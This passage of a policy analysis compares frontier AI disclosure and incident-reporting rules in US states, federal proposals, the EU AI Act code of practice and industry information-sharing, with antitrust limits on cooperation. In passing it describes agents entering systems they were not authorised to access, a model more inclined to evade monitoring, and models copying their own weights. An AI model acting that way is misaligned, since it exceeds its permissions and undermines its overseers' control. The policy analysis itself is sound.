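The details of New York's triggers, 24-hour rule and annual reports come from an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Illinois dates come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which says the act takes effect in two stages.

From 2027, a developer covered by all three laws that discovers an incident on 1 March will have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March, but can wait until 16 March to tell California. The shorter deadline helps only the authorities that receive the report. A rival about to launch a model with the same fault won't learn of the danger from any of these reports.

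Illinois requires independent audits, which neither of the others does. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), large developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. Penalties are up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. Rivals and the public may therefore get outside evidence of whether a developer keeps its promises, which would show its conduct more directly than anything California requires developers to publish. However, this evidence will come only once a year, and a developer can pass a compliance audit by following a weak framework.

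Two other California bills, in their 2025 drafts, deal with those who check AI companies. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register like this would show outsiders who the auditors are, but not what they found. SB 813 proposed private bodies that would certify AI models and report to the state each year.

### What Washington asks for

No federal statute written for frontier AI requires developers to publish a framework or report an incident. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote that at the start of December states were acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

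The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release and a clearinghouse for cybersecurity information. On his first day back in office, he had revoked an order by President Biden that placed mandatory requirements on developers (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the June order (Fortune, 2026). Developers that take part in the review give federal officials, but not rival developers, a view of their models before release.

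The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is broader but no more binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its wording at length. Each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways;
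- have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- set up an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

These commitments require reports to the company's own board, but not to the government, other developers, affected parties or the public. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It may still improve what each company knows about itself, which any disclosure depends on. A board will find it harder to treat a near miss as a badly configured test when an outside auditor reports it.

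But outsiders will struggle to compare the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to warn one another about incidents, although nothing obliges them to. Microsoft might not take part, because its chief executive attended the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

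On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will deal with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no description of the force's authority in the announcement, and no sign that it would enforce the accord.

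STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, said that the Force would have 120 days to review how people now report AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents. Counting from the announcement, its recommendations would be due on 1 February 2027. The Force is also supposed to consider what the government could do under existing law, so it might recommend a better reporting system that would not need new legislation from Congress.

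### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers developers that train models above the same 10^26 threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Act would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing safety. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would amount to central coordination in Lindblom's sense. California's office receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no comparable power.

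As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that reversed this. State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Outsiders would gain some view of this internal use, which is now largely hidden from them. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

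Other proposals directly address the gap in the state definitions. According to Crowell & Moring, a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell would require prompt reports of loss of control over autonomous agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards, all of which could happen without anyone being hurt. A bill by Representative Deborah Ross would make it easier to report and track AI flaws, but reporting would be voluntary.

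The main argument for a single national rule is cost. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued on the panel that Keith covered that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. On reporting, at least, the two positions are close. SB 53 already lets developers follow an equivalent federal rule in place of California's, and according to Davis Polk, the RAISE Act allows New York's office to approve federal alternatives. A strict federal duty could therefore replace several filings with one without Congress overriding any state law. The states would then depend on the federal government to tell them what it had learned.

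In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, and the bill died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Federal bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027 and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler did not expect one.

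## What does the EU code of practice make visible?

The European Union expects frontier developers to hand over much more information than California does, but most of it goes only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. These duties come from the AI Act, a law that binds all member states, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them.

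### How the Act and the code fit together

Article 53 of the Act covers every "provider" of a general-purpose model, broadly a company that develops one and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build products on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the model's training content.

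Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attack and theft, and report serious incidents.

The two articles don't specify how much testing is enough or what a report should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55.

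A company that signs the code gets a known route to compliance, because the Commission mainly checks whether the company does what the code describes. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the Safety and Security chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

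A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove that it meets them. EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current wording of Article 55, which requires such a company to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A non-signatory hasn't promised to report a cyberattack within five days, for example, so the AI Office may have to ask for facts that a signatory would send unprompted.

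OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). When the list first appeared in August 2025, xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show compliance with Article 53 by other means. Meta had refused to sign. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

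### What each document contains

| Document | Recipient | First due | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | AI Office on request; companies building on the model receive part of it | When the model goes on the market | When the facts change |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office, unredacted | Within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before release | After a review, at least every 12 months |
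| Model Report | AI Office, unredacted except where national security law requires | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office sees good faith and has an interim report | When the case for accepting the risk weakens; otherwise every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | The public, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | No fixed date | When the full versions change |
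| Summary of training content | The public | When the model goes on the market | Every six months if training continues, or sooner after a material change |

The Model Documentation Form belongs to the Transparency chapter. It records facts such as the model's architecture and size, where its training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form marks which entries are for the AI Office, for national authorities and for companies building on the model. Those companies can ask for their part and should normally get it within 14 days. The form helps them use the model properly but contains little information about how dangerous it is.

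The Copyright chapter has even less to do with safety. Signatories promise, among other things, to respect websites' machine-readable instructions not to collect their content and to give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

The Safety and Security Framework is the EU version of a safety framework. A signatory uses it to divide each main risk into tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The signatory gives these estimates to the AI Office but doesn't have to show them to its rivals. Officials can therefore prepare for a dangerous capability without revealing who is ahead, which could intensify a close race.

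The Model Report reveals the most. In it, Samwald and colleagues require the company to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must describe its safeguards and their limitations, attach available reports by outside evaluators, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must also tell the AI Office about new methods that materially change the risks, such as a more efficient architecture.

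A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval of its Model Report. It can send the report on launch day or, with an extension, send the full version three weeks later. Officials can use the report to investigate a model that is already on sale, but they may have no time to object before release. The Act separately requires a company to notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, which gives officials an earlier warning.

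The report must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models. This gives the AI Office some view of internal use. But a company only has to write a report once it releases a model, so a model it never releases doesn't need its own report.

Much less reaches the public. Signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's test for being at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

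The only document the Act requires every provider to publish is a summary of training content. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) explains that the summary covers the types and sources of data and how the provider collected them. Providers of open-source models must publish it too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as an example of who the summary should help. It would give a rival almost no information useful for deciding whether to delay a launch.

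### How OpenAI applies the code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's public summary under the code and its framework under SB 53. It sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model in the highest cyber tier, for example, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The tiers for loss of control are still mostly provisional, and the framework has none yet for harmful manipulation.

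A rival can see which capabilities worry OpenAI most, but it can't use this document to predict what OpenAI will do when a model reaches them. The safeguards appear in a general list, without a set for each tier. The document also omits the estimates of when OpenAI expects to reach the next tier, which the code requires only in the full version. (OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which describes its own approach to severe risks where that goes beyond the law.)

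OpenAI's wording on updates is looser than the code's. The code lets a signatory skip a six-monthly Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances include the tools it can use. OpenAI mentions only capabilities and considers an update unnecessary if they haven't "materially" changed. A model that has become more inclined to evade monitoring, but no more capable, would need a new report under the code's rule but might not need one under OpenAI's. The unredacted Framework may be stricter, but only the AI Office can check whether it is.

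OpenAI also describes how it handles incidents. It learns of possible incidents through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge their severity, investigate the cause and decide whether the law requires a report. They also consider whether to contact anyone else. OpenAI promises to meet the required deadlines, but the document doesn't state them, so readers have to find them in the code.

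### When something goes wrong

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that results in a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Commitment 9 of the code, which explains how signatories should track, document and report serious incidents, adds serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights by an intruder or by the model itself.

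| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. To avoid missing incidents, signatories promise to check outside sources such as news reports and incident databases, and to tell users and other third parties how to report problems.

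SB 53 does not require developers to report a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, but the code requires signatories to report it to the AI Office within five days. This is the code's clearest advantage over the Californian rule, because an early report may leave time to limit the damage.

The first report must give the dates, the harm, the victim or affected group, the model involved and the chain of events, as far as the company knows them. It must also cover the company's response and any recommendations it has for the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, adding an analysis of the root cause when it has one. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that its agent has carried out a serious cyberattack. Its first report is due by 6 March and, if it reports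 that day, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 10 April, the final report is due by 9 June. The AI Office therefore learns of the attack within days but may not get a full explanation of its cause for three months.

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. A common format should help officials compare incidents at different companies, but outsiders can't compare them this way unless someone releases the reports.

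Near misses don't need a report of their own. Samwald and colleagues ask a company to include patterns of near misses in an incident report if they seem connected to the incident, so this reporting happens only after a serious incident. The invented agent that entered a payroll company's system with a stray key is a borderline case. The developer has five days to report the login if it counts as a "serious" cybersecurity breach, but the chapter's glossary doesn't define "serious". If the login is treated as a near miss instead, nobody outside the company may ever hear of it. Real cases from 2026 raise the same difficulty.

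### What the AI Office can demand

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year and depended on providers' cooperation in the meantime. In March 2026 an AI Office official told Bertuzzi (2026) that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the training summaries the law already required. In May, Agence Europe reported that the Commission had welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 model and still hoped for access to Anthropic's Mythos.

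Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying, under *Article 91* of the AI Act. Under *Article 92*, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials carrying out such an evaluation may ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. They may also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see what they are testing. The Commission's powers, which are central coordination in Lindblom's sense, also let it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the model appears to break the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

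According to a law-firm note published by Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring or misleading the Commission is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office first used its power to request information in late August. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August. Some of the questions concerned safety. According to Nemko Digital, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. The other questions went to companies that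 had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked these companies for the summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law.

Reports differ on how many companies received each group. Mondaq counts more than 30 for training data and copyright alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave about 20 for copyright and about 10 for safety, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to about 30, which fits Borak's report of more than 30 companies in all, so that is the more likely total. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

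The missing summaries suggest that a legal duty to publish doesn't achieve much without enforcement, although models released before August 2025 have extra time to comply. Enforcement also takes people who can judge technical answers and have time to notice worrying results in Model Reports. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, and Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

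### Who learns what the AI Office knows

According to the code, the AI Office will apply Article 78 of the Act, which protects business secrets and other confidential information, to what signatories send it. Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information and issue warnings, so it doesn't justify complete silence after an incident.

National authorities in the EU are best placed to receive more information. Signatories send them incident reports where applicable, and they can ask the AI Office to obtain a model's technical documentation when they need it for supervision. Governments outside the EU receive no documents automatically under the code, but Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

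The public sees the published summaries and whatever the Commission chooses to announce about its enforcement. The Safety and Security chapter has no equivalent of California's yearly anonymised report on incidents. The chapter requires a signatory to identify the victim to the AI Office but not to inform the victim, so an affected party may learn even less than it needs. Other EU laws, such as those on personal data, may require the signatory to inform the victim. Some affected parties also cannot use the Commission's new complaints channel. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opens it to companies that have built an AI system on the model in question, which the payroll company has not.

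Formal proceedings can expose a rival's documents, but only to a few people. Under the European Commission's rules, a company facing a possible fine may appoint outside lawyers and technical experts to read the Commission's file, normally without redactions. These outsiders can't share confidential contents with the company's staff, and can use them only for the case and related proceedings. An expert who finds a rival's safety problem in the file therefore can't tell the client's engineers to look for it in their own models.

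Under the code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including another company's, can be grounds for a signatory to review its Framework and update its Model Report. But the signatory may not learn of the event, because the other company doesn't have to tell it. The AI Office could tell signatories about such events, and the Safety and Security chapter requires them to consider relevant information from the office when they identify risks. For example, the office could warn that agents have been using access keys left in public files, without naming the developer or revealing how its model works. Every signatory could then check its own agents. However, the chapter doesn't require the office to send such warnings.

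## What do the laboratories tell one another?

A developer that finds a fault other laboratories might share can warn them directly instead of relying on the AI Office to do it. Six American companies have had a formal channel for such warnings since March 2025, and some of them also work together outside it. Companies can use the channel to share technical detail that nobody would put in a system card. But it seems to be mainly about attacks on models, and outsiders can't tell how often a laboratory uses it to admit its own mistakes.

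### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-funded non-profit that began work in July 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the members signed a voluntary agreement after their experts and lawyers had spent a year working out its scope. It applies only to members and covers three categories of information:

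- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, which means planting harmful material in its training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they operate and what technical traces they leave.
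- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information. A member may use it to detect threats, develop models more safely, prepare for incidents, design evaluations, strengthen safeguards, do safety research, write internal policies, monitor for misuse, and find weaknesses in its own systems. Each use must serve safety or security. For example, if Anthropic told Google about a new jailbreak, Google could train its own model to resist it but couldn't mention it in a sales pitch against Anthropic.

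In the race models, jailbreaks are among the safest things for rivals to share, because sharing them helps each company protect its model without revealing who is ahead. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is riskier. A company that learns what a rival's model can now do also learns roughly how far the rival has got, and its executives will still know this even if there are limits on how they can use the information. The Forum brings together the teams that build safeguards, which may keep some of this information away from the people who plan launches.

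The three categories don't mention plans or internal use, and they only partly cover incidents. The developer whose agent entered a payroll company's system could share the event as a flaw in the model's intended functioning, or as a sign of autonomy. But the Forum's examples of flaws all involve someone attacking a model, and the agreement is voluntary, so the developer doesn't have to share anything.

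### What outsiders can't check

In a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum claimed that members had shared all three categories of information through a secure and confidential system, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have harmless or dangerous purposes. By May it was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

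Outsiders can't verify these claims. The Forum hasn't published the agreement's text, so they can't tell whether members must share anything, how soon, or what happens if a member misuses what it receives. The progress report doesn't give the number of items shared or break them down by company, so one member may have supplied nearly all of them. It also doesn't identify any safeguard that changed as a result. The Forum's only named examples date from before the agreement, when it alerted researchers at other firms to jailbreaks found by Anthropic and to OpenAI's reports on misuse. Both companies had published these findings anyway.

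Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many items members shared, how many members contributed, and how long a typical item took to reach the others. These figures would be of little use to attackers, and readers could use the last one to check whether the private channel is faster than the legal deadlines.

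### Should near misses stay in voluntary channels?

The Forum's May brief also advises governments to keep information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate. Response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering from it. Sharing, unlike reporting, goes in several directions and depends on trust. In the payroll case, cancelling the key would be response, notifying California's Office of Emergency Services would be reporting, and warning other laboratories that agents pick up stray keys would be sharing.

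The Forum considers voluntary sharing generally better than formal reporting for near misses and other early warnings. If the law required a report of every anomaly, officials would receive so many that they might overlook the serious ones. If telling other companies about a problem could trigger a duty to report it, companies would share less with each other. The Forum also warns that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports when the rules assume a company already knows the cause.

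Companies' fear of triggering a duty to report is a real problem, but a legislature can address it without exempting near misses. It could base the duty on the event itself, regardless of whether the company has discussed it with anyone, and stop regulators from using a report to punish the company that sent it. The number of reports depends on where the law sets the threshold, which could exclude everyday anomalies but still cover an agent that enters a stranger's payroll system without breaking anything. To meet a deadline under the EU code, a company can already file a first report based on what it knows so far and explain the root cause later.

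A private channel between developers also leaves out affected parties and governments, which both need to act. If the developer in the payroll case were a Forum member and told only the other five, they could check their own agents, but the key would still work and the payroll company wouldn't know. The Forum lists affected parties among those involved in incident response but doesn't recommend when to notify them. Governments may also miss a pattern if, for example, four companies have the same near miss and tell only one another.

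In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a House subcommittee in June, the Forum's executive director said that many companies already brief governments voluntarily (Meserole, 2026). He urged policymakers to build on these channels instead of creating new ones. But he also described policymakers' awareness of the trend in AI's cyber capabilities as "relatively low", 14 months after the Forum's members had agreed to tell one another about such capabilities. This suggests that what the laboratories know doesn't reliably reach governments on its own, though officials may have received briefings and paid little attention.

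Australia's government is moving towards compulsory reporting. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, the government called the disclosure inadequate. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an official review recommended that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports on misaligned behaviour and on cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommended exploring protections to support reporting of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government accepted the recommendations, but the legislative plan it announced in November doesn't mention limits on how officials may use the contents of a report. Without such limits, companies would have good reason to report as little as possible.

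### Cooperation outside the Forum

In April 2026, American laboratories were working together to stop others from copying their models through the models' outputs. In this technique, which Meserole calls adversarial distillation, someone collects a powerful model's answers on an industrial scale, against the provider's terms of service, and trains another model on them. Meserole argues that the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse it if its developer releases it openly. That is a serious safety concern, but the companies would want to stop copying even if it were harmless, because a cheap copy takes their customers. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share information when doing so would put them at a disadvantage.

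OpenAI and Anthropic took a bigger commercial risk in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and both published their results. A developer can leave an awkward test out of its own system card, but it has less control when a competitor chooses the tests. The models were already on the market, so the results came too late to affect their release. The tests also could not show either company how the other was using its unreleased models.

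A third exchange became public on 15 September 2026, when Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the same day that one subject was a common standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of its most advanced systems (The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

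### A standards body of their own

The three companies tentatively plan to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes these details to The Information's unnamed sources and did not independently verify them. The companies first wanted federal oversight but now plan to go ahead without it, because a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

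Their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA works under a federal regulator and can bar a firm from the business. Nobody has yet explained what the new authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 李, gives more detail on the planned work. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

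The most important detail for coordination is who would receive the incident reports. If every member received them, a laboratory could learn of a rival's fault within days instead of waiting for California's yearly summary. If they went only to the authority's staff, rivals might learn no more than they do under the state laws. Common rules for auditors would also help outsiders compare the audits that the White House accord requires.

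### Who is outside

| Arrangement | Companies taking part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern |
| Cross-evaluation of 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Safety tests on each other's released models |
| Talks on a standards body | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Common rules for testing, incident reports and auditors |
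| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls and outside audits |

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Nvidia are outside the Forum but have signed the accord. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to discuss carrying it out, and the companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Those meetings could let xAI's engineers hear about problems at other laboratories, but the announced milestones all concern what each company does internally.

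The planned standards authority may leave out more companies. According to 李, its first round of assessments probably wouldn't include Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to new competitors. The Forum announced in February that it would try sharing information with frontier developers that aren't members, but it didn't name any.

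No Chinese developer belongs to any of the four arrangements. American laboratories discuss Chinese companies largely as a threat, and Meserole mentioned DeepSeek in his testimony as a company accused of copying US models. If the Forum's members find a weakness in a widely used type of safeguard, Chinese models may well have it too, but their developers will have to find it themselves unless someone publishes it or a government passes it on. Members that wanted to warn those developers directly might also face US export controls, another area where Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share.

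### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce it in the United States, issued a statement on sharing cybersecurity information. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, they considered properly designed exchanges unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant exchanges of technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, not of prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

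Suppose one laboratory tells another that a certain kind of prompt defeats its safeguards. The second laboratory fixes its own model, and the two compete as hard as before. Now suppose the first laboratory reveals that it won't release its next model until September. The second had been rushing to launch in June and can now take three more months. It might use them for safety tests, or it might spend less on improving the model and keep charging for the old one. An antitrust enforcer would struggle to tell which result the companies had intended.

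Antitrust law conflicts with mutual restraint because the monitoring that sustains restraint in the lag model also sustains cartels. Some of the information that would best support restraint is therefore the most likely to draw antitrust scrutiny when laboratories share it.

The Forum's categories don't all carry the same legal risk. According to Mondaq, exchanges about vulnerabilities, malicious uses, defensive techniques and incident reports can resemble the cybersecurity sharing that the agencies accepted. Discussions of model capabilities, release timing, investment in training and the pace of innovation come closer to violating antitrust law. This difference may be one reason the Forum limits its third category to dangerous capabilities. It also makes antitrust law a poor excuse for not telling other laboratories about an incident.

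A laboratory may also slow down on its own after learning of a rival's accident, which is parametric adjustment. Laboratories run a legal risk when they promise one another to slow down, because a court could treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give such promises only partial protection.

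### What the enforcers said in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three days later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He suspected that the companies wanted protection from competitors.

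Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to the companies' concerns. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, but none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, so they may have taken their request elsewhere. Still, if antitrust law were the main thing stopping laboratories from telling one another about incidents, a meeting with Woodward would have been an easy way to find out what they could share.

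Two former enforcers also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws were sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Lehane likewise saw no need for a waiver for OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

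The case for legislation is that uncertainty about the law can deter even lawful cooperation. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argued in August that a proposed bill would help prevent this. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An exemption limited to those subjects would protect a warning about an agent that had escaped its developer's control, but not an agreement to delay a launch. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to attach an AI exemption to the annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Senate failed to open debate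 on its version of that bill in July and still hadn't done so by early November.

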